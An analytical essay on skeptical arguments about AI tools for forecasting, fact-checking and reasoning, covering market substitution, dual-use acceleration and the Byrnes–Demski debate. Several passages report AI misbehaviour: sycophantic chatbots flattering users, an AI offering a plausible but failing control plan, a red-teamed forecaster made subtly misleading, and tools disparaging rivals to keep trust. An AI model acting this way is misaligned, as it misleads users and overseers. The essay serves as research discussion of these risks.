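# Skeptical arguments about AI for epistemics: markets, dual use, conflicting values and the priority of alignment

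## What epistemic AI is and what its skeptics deny

Epistemic AI, or "AI for epistemics", means AI systems and tools that help people reach true beliefs and sound judgments. The usual examples are AI forecasters, fact-checkers and research assistants. Since early 2024, a small circle of researchers and funders, most of whom worry about catastrophic risks from AI, has argued that people should deploy such tools quickly, before AI becomes dangerous. Skeptics reply that companies will build the tools anyway, that the same work speeds up the development of dangerous AI, that better reasoning does not settle conflicts over values and power, or that making AI systems safe has to come first.

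### Three tools

An AI forecaster takes a question about the future and returns a probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 essay, describes the usual design, in which a frontier model such as ChatGPT or Claude runs inside a "scaffold", a program that guides it through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to start helper agents. Anyone can score the forecast once the outcome is known. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a lower average over many questions is better. The outcome serves here as ground truth, an independent answer used to score a system's output.

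A good score doesn't make a forecast useful. In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for projects from a large philanthropic funder, the staff point out that a candidate's odds moving from 45 to 60 percent will change few people's plans, whereas an estimate of emissions under a given carbon tax might. Distance in time is a harder problem. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), expects plenty of training data for questions about tomorrow's news and none for questions more than a year out. Finnveden would have researchers learn which kinds of argument work on questions that resolve within a year, then carry the lessons over. (Forethought is a research nonprofit that studies the transition to very advanced AI.)

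A fact-checker takes a claim, searches for sources, follows those sources to their own sources, and returns a verdict. A fact-tracer works similarly but returns the claim's history. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) includes a version called "community notes for everything", which adds context that a large share of readers find helpful to possibly misleading content. Fewer of this tool's judgments can be checked against a right answer. Whether a statistic was misquoted has a right answer, but whether a true statistic misleads without some further fact is a matter of editorial judgment.

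There are no known correct answers against which to check an aid to moral reasoning. One design in the same series is a Socratic coach that helps people through tricky situations. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Finnveden suggested that a system that knows a great deal about a person's views could search them for contradictions, or show on demand how someone of another ideology would receive an argument. It is hard to tell whether such a tool works. Forethought's essay *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026) argues that a clarification may satisfy people without clarifying anything, and that a developer who trains a system on human approval may end up with a persuasive one.

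A tool can also give correct answers and still go unused, so Finnveden separates work that improves AI's ability to figure things out, relative to its other abilities, from work that gets AI's findings spread and rightly trusted. Work on capability includes having AI systems write and resolve huge numbers of forecasting questions for other systems to train on. Work on trust includes setting up an independent organization to grade popular AI systems for truthfulness, and it has to guard against too much trust as well as too little. Finnveden wrote far more about capability but attributed that to how the essay came about.

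Forethought wrote in April 2026 that the quality of the underlying models had been the main obstacle two years earlier, but that many useful tools could now run on existing models and nobody had built them. It expects computing power, adoption and ground truth to become the bottlenecks as AI does more of the building. Adoption looks especially difficult. Finnveden concedes that judgmental forecasting never took off among human professionals, and guesses that it helped too little for an outsider who used it to beat an experienced insider who didn't. AI forecasters may be adopted more easily, since AI developers already score everything and the advantage over human experts should eventually be large. But that is a guess about institutions, and the record so far counts against it.

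### Who makes the case, and who pays

The argument for making these tools a priority depends on two ideas. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a piece of work and what would have happened without it. If a nonprofit releases a fact-checker in March and a company would have released an equally good one in June, the nonprofit's counterfactual impact is three months of fact-checking. Differential technological development means changing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

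Finnveden set out the case in January 2024 and refined it that August. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt then made the largest request. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), they proposed that perhaps 30 percent of the people in the existential-risk field should already be focusing on such applications, and thought that more than half might reasonably do so later. Besides epistemic tools, their figure covers tools for coordination, such as automated negotiators, and tools aimed at particular dangers, such as automated research into AI safety.

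80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, took up the argument in September 2025 but asked for less. Its *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* asks for a few hundred people and lists the work as only "sometimes recommended", below the organization's top priorities, because the field is immature, nobody knows which projects will matter, and some could do harm. It adds that Forethought is more optimistic and may be right. Forethought's 2026 essays address other audiences. The design sketches are for people who might build the tools, and *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues for winning over AI companies, philanthropists and governments that could pay for very large amounts of computing.

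These documents are not fully independent. 80,000 Hours drew extensively on Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, and Finnveden had substantial input into Coefficient Giving's call. They are probably best treated as one argument that several people have worked on.

Funding for epistemic AI is small and unsteady. Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8–10 million on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, with a typical grant between $100,000 and $1 million. It stopped taking applications on February 7, 2026, and announced on February 25 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund has been inactive since March 30, though Coefficient Giving still makes key forecasting grants from other budgets. The fund's page doesn't include a reason for the closure, so skeptics can't cite it as evidence that the funder agrees with them.

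A single award of about the same size went to Cornell University in October 2026. According to *Cornell team wins $10M to build tools for trust and public debate* (2026), a local news report, the Laude Institute is giving the team $10 million over several years to build tools that let communities set rules for the AI systems that join their discussions and check whether the systems follow them. Awards to individuals are much smaller. Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks in 2025. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* introduces 24 people with grants of $1,000 to $10,000 each, so the whole round totals no more than $240,000. Open calls include Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* for open-source research assistants and automated forecasters.

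Together these announcements come to roughly $20 million, though the amount actually paid will be lower. Including related efforts would raise the total. For example, the Simons Foundation (2026) launched a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with AI, and some of that money may go to checking what AI systems produce. Even so, 80,000 Hours calls the existing projects a drop in the ocean compared with the billions going into more general AI agents. The total also excludes what AI companies spend on making their own models more accurate, which is almost certainly a larger sum.

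### The chain of claims

The proponents' case has four links.

1. Better tools improve high-stakes decisions.
2. Extra work brings the tools into use sooner.
3. That work speeds up dangerous AI by less.
4. In the hands that get them, the tools do more good than harm.

The claim about decisions rests on the idea that most catastrophes would be mistakes, which good advice could prevent. In the discussion of *Good AI epistemics as an offramp*, a LessWrong forum post, one contributor gives a hopeful version and labels it a "fake story". In it, trustworthy AI advisers simulate the results of possible policies and warn that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) would be dangerous, and humanity coordinates around the warning. None of the proponents' essays describes an AI tool changing a decision of anything like that size. For now, the claim is a plausible extrapolation from smaller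 decisions.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine bringing a key application forward by decades. They expect a gain of perhaps a few weeks or months for fashionable or obviously profitable tools, and many months or even years for tools that the market rewards less or that are harder to picture. 80,000 Hours adds that products often lag behind the technology that makes them possible. It cites COVID-19 vaccines, which came in late 2020 even though researchers had proven the underlying mRNA technology by the mid-2000s. The example is weaker than it looks, because nobody could have made the vaccine before the virus appeared in 2019. A better example would be a tool that people already need and could already build, which Forethought believes is true of several of its sketches.

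The claim about side effects depends on whether developers can make AI better at understanding the world without making it equally better at building things. Finnveden counts forecasting, policy and philosophy as understanding, and coding, AI research and robotics as building. Building usually provides quicker feedback and allows more exact models, while understanding draws on messier and more political material, so methods that help with one may help less with the other. Finnveden describes this as a tendency with exceptions.

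80,000 Hours guesses that truly malicious actors are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed coordination. But it cautions that the most powerful actors get the best technology first by default, so somebody may have to put real effort into spreading access to the tools.

Someone who gives each of the four links an 80 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole chain 41 percent. That might still be worth pursuing if the danger is large enough. A link can also hold partially, since a tool can arrive slightly sooner or improve only some decisions. So it matters how much sooner the tool arrives and what is given up to get it.

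### Counting in months

In *Project ideas*, Finnveden asks whether AI will be able to analyze the coming problems before it can cause them, or only afterward. None of the proponents puts this into symbols, but a few symbols make the disagreement easier to see. Suppose extra work brings an epistemic tool into use s months earlier (the speed-up) and also brings dangerous AI t months earlier (the side effect). Without that work, the tool would come into use at date E and dangerous AI would arrive at date D, giving people a lead of D − E months. With it, the lead is (D − t) − (E − s) = (D − E) + (s − t), so the extra work changes the lead by s − t months.

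Suppose a project brings a forecaster into use six months early and dangerous AI one month early, for a net gain of five months. If the forecaster would otherwise have arrived three months after the dangerous AI, it now arrives two months before it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt have this case in mind when they write that small boosts could flip the order of key capabilities. If the forecaster would have arrived a year after the dangerous AI, it is still seven months late. If it would have arrived two years before, another five months may add little. The same gain can be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending on when the two would otherwise have arrived, which nobody knows.

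The sum is crude, because danger won't arrive on a single day and different tools address different dangers. But it does emphasize use, since even a brilliant forecaster has an s of zero if no government or company consults it.

On the market argument, s is close to zero because firms with far more money would have shipped the tool at about the same time. People who hold this view can accept that the tool is excellent and will save lives, and deny only that extra work by outsiders changes when it ships.

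The dual-use argument concerns t. A technology is dual-use if it serves both protective and harmful ends. Better reasoning looks like a clear example, since an AI system that reasons better about the world may also reason better about how to build stronger AI. If t is as large as s, the work gains no lead, however useful the tool is, and if t is larger, the work has made matters worse. The alignment researchers Steven Byrnes and Abram Demski have disagreed over a version of this worry.

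A skeptic who makes the values argument can accept any figures for s and t, because they dispute how much the extra months are worth. Two governments that both want to control the most powerful AI systems may agree on every forecast and use the forecasts to outmaneuver each other. The argument is an objection to the claim that better tools improve decisions, and also to the claim that they do more good than harm when used by those who get them.

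Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, including when nobody can check their work. One form of the alignment argument is that, until researchers have achieved this, nobody should rely on AI advice about the questions where checking is hardest. A longer lead could then do damage, because people would have more time to come to trust bad advice. The other form is about opportunity cost. The tools may work as their makers hope, but the same people might have done more good in alignment research. An estimate of s − t is not enough to answer this objection without a similar estimate for alignment research. The objection applies most strongly to Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's 30 percent, though some of those people would be working on automating alignment research.

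## Whether companies will build these tools anyway

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) favor extra work on these tools, but in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* they concede that such work can have no effect and list the ways this can happen.

### Where the months go

In the simplest case, companies take the best opportunities first. If a tool is easy to build and sell, a company is probably selling it already, which leaves nonprofits with the tools that are hard to build or hard to sell.

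Displacement is harder to see. Suppose a startup is about to raise money for a public fact-checker when a philanthropist announces a free one. The investors back out and the engineers find other work. The world gets one fact-checker, as it would have without the grant. If the startup's would have been better, the grant did harm. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think market pressures may keep returning a tool's progress to its earlier course unless the funder keeps working to change it.

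Better AI can also cancel the gain. Work that takes a team a year now may later take AI agents an afternoon. The team would still have a head start, but others could then easily reproduce everything it built. Or a new model may make the tool obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software.

Computer scientists call a version of this the "bitter lesson", after a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton. Methods that use more computation tend to overtake methods that people build by hand from their knowledge of the problem. For example, chess programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs that encoded what strong players know. In the 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden took up this point, at a time when many AI forecasting systems followed fixed steps, such as finding how often similar events had happened and then adjusting for recent news. Finnveden expects later systems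 to move freely between such considerations, and much of the work that improves AI's judgment in the short run to stop mattering after a couple of years.

A speed-up can shrink quickly. Suppose a company would ship a forecaster in month 18 and a funded team ships an equally good one in month 10. The speed-up, s, is eight months. But if a general model released in month 12 does the same job with no scaffold, people would have had a good forecaster by then anyway, so s is only two months. It could be even smaller, because s counts months of use. If the funded tool takes until month 13 to find users, and the general model reaches its existing users immediately, s is zero.

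Two months matter only if someone makes an important decision during them. If such decisions come at random, about once every two years, the chance that at least one falls within a given two months is about 8 percent, compared with 28 percent for eight months. A team that knows the date of a summit or a vote can improve those odds by planning around it.

80,000 Hours argues that a short speed-up can also carry forward, because even a project that others overtake may attract investment or build knowledge that brings later tools sooner. This is plausible, but the later gains are subject to the same losses. If each tool passes on half of its speed-up to the next, a two-month gain shrinks to one month for the second tool and two weeks for the third.

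### What companies already sell

The skeptics' best evidence comes from forecasting. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The best system came from a company called Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which often call for judgment about one-off events.

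The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer, but the institute itself concedes that the extrapolation gets less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

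Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem by giving its professional forecasters and the bots the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on December 1 that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20.03 points. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did, and a 0.26-point gap means about a quarter of one percent less. The best individual humans are still ahead. When Metaculus ranked everyone separately, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

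Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with the site's human users. De Neufville (2026) found in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August. De Neufville works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

Anyone can buy a forecast of this kind. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used a FutureSearch product to estimate the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. For $8, it gave a 7 percent chance in five minutes, with 212 sources. A startup founder told Alexander that another system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Luck may explain part of that, but stories like it attract investors. A philanthropist who wants more good forecasters therefore has to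 ask what a grant would add.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, put ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialized forecasters in November and expected them to match top humans by the end of the year. On that estimate, a funded forecaster that only keeps up with the best startups would be about six months ahead of general chatbots.

Results from the Metaculus tournaments count against the bitter lesson, at least for now. Metaculus enters simple bots, which mostly put one standard prompt to an off-the-shelf model. The best of these came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, so scaffolds have been gaining value as the models improve. Hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots that spring. This is a problem for both sides, because it means that outsiders can compete without a company's budget and that people will build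 good forecasters for fun and a little prize money, without a grant.

There is less evidence on research assistants. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both offer "deep research" tools, which read many sources and write up conclusions. It is harder to establish how much people use them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, but that figure covers use for every purpose.

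AI costs are falling fast enough to make cheap imitation a serious worry. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives the example of a 75 percent score on a test of PhD-level science, which cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and a few hundredths of a cent within 18 months. If the $8 forecast followed the general trend, it would cost about 60 cents after one year and 5 cents after two.

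Buyers may not see savings on that scale. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that the price per completed task has stopped falling, because newer "reasoning" models use so much more text per task that it outweighs the fall in the price of text. This is compatible with Roodman's figure, since matching last year's tool gets cheap very quickly even though the best current tool stays expensive. Roodman's figure is the relevant one for the argument about imitation, because a tool that a funded team finishes today will soon be cheap to match.

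### What the market may leave out

Proponents reply that companies build only what is profitable. 80,000 Hours expects firms to make forecasters for financial trading but sees much less commercial pressure to predict other things or to build sophisticated tools for ethical reasoning. Its view of forecasting has not held up well. Alexander's question about colds had no obvious use in trading, but the commercial product answered it because a system that can research one kind of question can usually research another. Companies can therefore supply public-interest forecasts even when demand for them is weak.

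Conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if someone adopts a given policy, are a better candidate for a gap. Officials need this kind most. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer them, but nobody has shown that they work. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary questions. The institute is now building a better test. It is also using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study cause and effect, since a researcher can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows. Forecasts about AI itself are also weak. In summer 2026, top forecasters, human and AI, gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Companies already supply both kinds of forecast, but buyers have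 no way to tell whether they are any good.

The reply is stronger for ethical reasoning, which no trader is paying for. A general model's research skill also doesn't obviously carry over to a subject where nobody can grade the answers.

Sycophancy is stronger evidence that the market will go wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of its release because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them indiscriminately. OpenAI later said that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that users who tried the update in small tests had seemed to like it.

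Controlled studies have also found that people prefer sycophantic chatbots. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel of their own. People who used a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers better and were more willing to use it again. Steve Rathje and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots. Participants thought the chatbots that agreed with them were unbiased and the ones that disagreed were highly biased.

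A company that trains on user satisfaction could therefore ship something called a research assistant on schedule, while the tool people needed never appears. In that case the worked example is wrong to count the months between the two products, because the commercial one in month 18 isn't a substitute for the funded one in month 10. But OpenAI withdrew its update after users complained in public, so firms seem to correct flattery that their customers notice. People who think an agreeable chatbot is unbiased have no reason to complain, and a commercial product is most likely to fail them. The problem is probably smaller where customers lose money on wrong answers, which may partly explain why forecasting has gone so well.

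Wei Dai, who has written for years about whether AI will be good at philosophy, thinks the gap is wide and getting wider. Developers now improve models largely by training them on tasks with answers that a computer can check, which works for mathematics and code. Dai sees AI speeding up fields where feedback is quick and easy to get, which Dai says include manipulating people, but doing little for philosophy, long-range strategy or even economics. Dai tests AI systems by giving them a paper in an unfamiliar field and asking whether its conclusions are reasonable. Dai doesn't trust the answers and can barely see any improvement.

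The Metaculus results suggest that Dai draws the line in slightly the wrong place. Forecasting political events takes messy judgment, yet AI systems went from far behind the professionals to roughly level in about a year. Forecasts eventually prove right or wrong, though, which gave developers something to train on. Dai's pessimism is still reasonable for questions that no outcome ever settles. Companies will probably be slow to build tools for those questions, which leaves room for others. But a funded team would face the same lack of feedback with less money, so a large gap in the market does not guarantee a large s.

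Outsiders can create some feedback. Finnveden proposes an experiment in which a "red team" tries to make an AI forecaster as subtly misleading as possible, and researchers see whether the people taking its advice notice. If they don't, nobody should trust similar advice on questions that resolve too far in the future to test. A company has little reason to pay for an experiment that might make its product look bad.

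Forethought also worries that a mediocre tool could win people's trust before better ones exist and then keep it, partly by promoting itself and disparaging its rivals. If so, a good tool released two months before a bad one could keep its users for years. But a funded tool may itself be the mediocre one that becomes entrenched. Forethought answers that some tool will get the first-mover advantage in any case, and that careful people shouldn't leave it to careless ones. This is sensible, but it rests on a guess about how loyal users will be, and Forethought gives no example of an epistemic tool that kept undeserved trust in this way.

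### Few people pay for accuracy

Weak demand leaves room for nonprofits, but it also makes their work harder. Ozzie Gooen argues in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* that few people care much about high-quality intellectual work, even though Gooen supports building AI systems for strategic judgment and runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which makes software for estimates and forecasts. Gooen thinks the most popular commentators are better at marketing than at analysis, and that many people would take some time to notice even a 50 percent gain in forecast accuracy.

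Gooen disputes the assumption that technology companies will rush to build these tools. In Gooen's hypothetical example, getting the big strategic questions 20 percent more right adds only half a percent to a firm's profit growth, so the firm has better things to spend on. The market would therefore underinvest, and a funder's money could make a real difference to which tools exist.

Philanthropic funding may make very little difference to which tools people use, because a tool that no customer would pay for may also go unused when it is free. Gooen says that forecasting organizations have struggled to produce estimates that are relevant to decisions, and that decision-makers often ignore the ones that are. When leaders choose badly, the cause is often a conflict of interest or stubbornness, and someone was already recommending the right course.

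Gooen doesn't conclude that the work is hopeless, and guesses that if transformative AI were five years away, building such systems and winning institutions' trust in them might take three of those years. If trust takes that long to build, starting early is valuable even if the software soon becomes obsolete, provided people transfer their trust to its replacement. They may, since someone used to consulting an AI forecaster before making a decision can quickly switch to a better one. But their trust may instead be in a particular organization or the person who did the analysis for them, in which case it might not transfer.

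### What is still worth funding

Forethought argued in 2026 that the bottleneck is moving from building tools to computing power, adoption and ground truth, which concedes a good deal to the skeptics. Once AI does most of the development, whoever has the most computing power can build a strong tool quickly, and a grant of a few hundred thousand dollars is small compared with an AI company's budget. This makes it hard to justify another general-purpose forecaster or literature-search assistant, or any scaffold that works with only one generation of models.

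Data that someone has to collect as events happen are a better investment. For instance, Forethought suggests recording researchers' internal discussions so that developers can later train systems to do the same kind of research. If nobody records those discussions, cheaper computing won't recover them. The case is less clear for having AI systems write and resolve forecasting questions, one of Finnveden's favorite projects. Finnveden worried in 2024 that the models weren't quite good enough and that the job might be much easier one generation later, which was a reason to wait.

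The case for independent testing also holds if companies build these tools anyway, and testing suits organizations that can't afford to build them. Forethought proposes that these organizations publish evaluations, which cost less than products and give the larger developers a reason to improve. Buyers have little reason to believe a company's tests of its own forecaster. Conditional forecasts are a good example, because several firms already sell them and a ministry could learn from a public test whether to rely on them.

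The remaining candidate is getting a particular institution to use a tool, which could be one a company already sells, before a particular decision. Some of this would be dull work, such as dealing with an agency's privacy rules or teaching its staff to ask questions precise enough to forecast. Better general models won't do this work on their own, and a team that does it speeds up the tool's use even if it never writes any software. Finnveden would like to see governments use AI forecasting, but suspected in 2024 that they would be harder to work with than other users and preferred to refine the tools elsewhere first. AI forecasters are now about as good as professionals, so that reason for waiting has mostly gone.

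## Whether better reasoning brings dangerous AI closer, and whether alignment must come first

The dual-use argument concerns t, the number of months by which epistemic work brings dangerous AI earlier. The work can raise t by attracting money and attention to AI in general, or by producing a reasoning skill that AI developers also need. Building a system that reasons better might speed up AI research, while teaching an agency's staff to use a forecaster already on sale has almost no such effect.

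### Core and peripheral tools

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt class some applications, such as automated negotiators, as peripheral to core AI progress. A better negotiator doesn't help anyone train a better model, so it can only affect when dangerous AI arrives indirectly. It could speed up that arrival by adding to the hype that attracts investment, or delay it by drawing talented people away from other AI work. They expect the net effect to be very small. The same reasoning seems to apply to a fact-checker that runs on an existing model.

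The roughly $20 million in announced grants for AI reasoning will hardly sway investors who are already putting billions into general AI agents. But some proponents want to attract investment. In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden hopes to impress frontier AI companies and governments with what AI advice can do, so that they start investing in it. Finnveden also favors good benchmarks, partly because developers may spend a long time trying to beat them. If this works, far more money will go into AI reasoning than any grant could supply, and the companies will decide what else to do with the results.

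AI for epistemics drawing talented people away from other work is reassuring only if they would otherwise have been making AI more powerful. If they would have been doing alignment research, dangerous AI arrives just as soon and the world is less prepared for it.

Automated research is more closely tied to AI progress, because tools that automate one field may help to automate others, including AI research. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that this is a drawback. They would weigh the benefit of having the tool early against how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole came later, but they don't estimate the size of either.

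### Three days or one

The sharpest dispute about the reasoning skill itself began in February 2025, when Demski suggested in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* that people worried about AI safety should do and publish some research that they would normally keep quiet for fear of speeding up AI. "Slop" is low-quality AI output, and Demski was concerned with the kind that looks fine at first glance. When Demski asked language models for new proofs, they often assumed the conclusion in one of the steps, and the error took longer to find with each new model.

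The proposal responds to a story from another alignment researcher, John Wentworth. An AI company asks an early, powerful AI system how to control a much smarter successor. The system returns a plausible plan that doesn't work. Nobody can test the plan without building the successor, so the company adopts it and builds the successor. The AI system isn't plotting anything, but it still leads the company into a fatal mistake. Demski proposes making AI more "coherent". A coherent system would apply what it knows in one context wherever else it is relevant, follow reasons instead of rationalizing an answer, and know the limits of its knowledge.

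In the discussion under Demski's post, Byrnes objected that AI that produces slop is just AI that doesn't work very well, so curing slop makes AI more powerful. Byrnes thinks the main thing AI still needs to become dangerous is the ability to form a correct and coherent understanding of any complex domain, which is roughly what Demski wants to give it.

Another participant, restating Demski's case, imagined research that brings helpful abilities three days earlier and dangerous ones one day earlier, so people gain two days of lead between the two. Byrnes put the ratio at one to one, in which case the lead doesn't grow and the dangerous abilities still arrive a day sooner. That takes a day from everyone whose work doesn't depend on the helpful ones, such as legislators drafting a safety law. They lose time even at three to one, where gaining two months of lead means bringing the dangerous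 abilities a month closer.

Byrnes also had an argument for why the ratio can't be much better. A system that extrapolated badly to unfamiliar problems wouldn't count as superintelligent, so AI must learn to extrapolate well at some point before superintelligence. Byrnes expects the time between that point and superintelligence to be about the same whether AI gains the skill tomorrow or in twenty years. Gaining it early would lengthen that time only if something else delayed superintelligence. The obvious candidate is computing power, and Byrnes thinks the world already has far more than enough, but acknowledges that many people disagree.

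Demski conceded much of this and expected anti-slop research to speed up dangerous capabilities, but denied that the lead is the right thing to maximize. Demski argued that there is no single finish line and that extinction would come after people had made many mistakes. Demski illustrated this with an admittedly extreme story about a researcher who invents a way to make language models apply their knowledge consistently. If the researcher keeps it secret, two years later a model called GPT7 produces brilliant arguments for inadequate safety measures, the industry adopts those measures, and humanity dies out. If the researcher publishes it, the same model assesses its own proposals realistically, and AI progress is faster but much safer.

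Neither of them put it this way, but they disagree about whether an inequality holds. Suppose the research lowers the chance of a fatal mistake by r percentage points but results in t months of lost time, and each lost month raises that chance by c points. The research is worth doing if r is greater than c × t. If one month is lost, and a lost month adds half a point of risk, the research has to remove more than half a point. Demski can therefore accept a ratio of one to one and still favor the research.

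Byrnes has reason to think that r is close to zero. Developers can fool themselves without help from AI, and some, in Byrnes's view, already wrongly believe they have solved alignment. Demski admitted that the proposal depends to some extent on developers holding back if their own AI system answered "I don't know" when asked whether the next step was safe. If they would carry on regardless, Demski agreed, then sharing almost any insight that improves AI is a bad idea. The disagreement is therefore partly about how AI companies behave, not just about reasoning.

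Byrnes also asked why slop wouldn't ruin an AI system's ideas for improving AI as much as its ideas for making AI safe. Demski's answer, which I think is the best point on that side, is that a company can quickly test whether a change improves a model and discard changes that don't, but it can't quickly test the change's long-term effects. Sloppy AI can therefore speed up AI development while giving bad advice about where that development leads. Demski can ask a model for a computer-checkable version of its proof and count the attempt as a failure if the model can't produce one, but nobody can check a long-term safety plan that way.

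The two disagree less about modest tools. Byrnes favored using weak AI systems for epistemic help, as long as nobody could easily turn them into dangerous ones. His example was a LessWrong bot for jargon, which helps safety researchers slightly and is extremely unlikely to bring dangerous AI closer. The one-to-one ratio applies to general improvements in reasoning, but hardly at all to a fact-checker.

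### Does understanding come apart from building?

Besides quicker feedback, Finnveden has other reasons for thinking that developers can improve "understanding", such as forecasting, ahead of "building", such as AI research. One is that building is more modular. An engineer can improve a battery while knowing little about the car, whereas someone forecasting a war has to combine economics, military history and the attitudes of two governments, and correct for political bias. These differences affect which methods help with each kind of task. Byrnes could accept them all and still reply that an AI system able to forecast the war could easily improve the battery.

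Test scores give some evidence about whether understanding and general capability are the same thing. If they are, models that rank high on one should rank high on the other. Researchers measure this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both tests, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

Comparing safety benchmarks with general capability became a prominent method in AI safety in 2024, with a paper on "safetywashing" by Ren and colleagues. They found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed a general capability score, so a developer could appear to make progress on safety just by making a more capable model. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found the same problem in several areas. For example, rankings on a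 popular test of social bias agreed better with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. A benchmark labelled "epistemic" could mislead in the same way if it mostly measures general capability.

Two papers from the Forecasting Research Institute apply the method to forecasting. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) had models predict events in the strategy game Freeciv. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) also asked for numbers, such as the size of a treasury or a count of measles cases, and had each model give a range of likely values. Both papers compare the results with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard benchmarks. A positive figure in the table means more capable models made better forecasts.

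| Forecast | Correlation with general capability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world events, yes or no | +0.68 | Lee and colleagues |
| Freeciv events, yes or no | +0.48 | Lee and colleagues |
| Freeciv quantities, 30 turns ahead | +0.67 | Merrill and colleagues |
| Freeciv quantities, 210 turns ahead | −0.42 | Merrill and colleagues |
| Measles cases, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 | Merrill and colleagues |
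| Measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 | Merrill and colleagues |

Each figure is based on 23 to 31 models, so the margins of error are wide. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. That share is 46 percent for yes-or-no questions about the real world and 23 percent for the Freeciv version. General capability clearly matters for these forecasts, but at least half of the variation comes from other factors, including chance.

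The negative figures are more surprising. Merrill and colleagues traced them to series whose growth accelerates and then reverses. In simulated epidemics the correlation was −0.62, but it was +0.61 when growth was steady before the same kind of drop. The stronger models were better at spotting the accelerating growth and raised the top of their range to follow it, so they were further off when the growth stopped. A little context sometimes fixed this. For example, telling the models which country's COVID-19 cases they were forecasting, and from what date, moved the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39.

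Context made no difference on the hyperinflation problems, although the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers to direct questions. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could end the inflation but followed the trend anyway, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high. This is almost exactly the fault Demski described, since the model had the relevant knowledge and didn't use it. The stronger models also did worse on these problems, which counts against Byrnes's view that slop is simply weakness.

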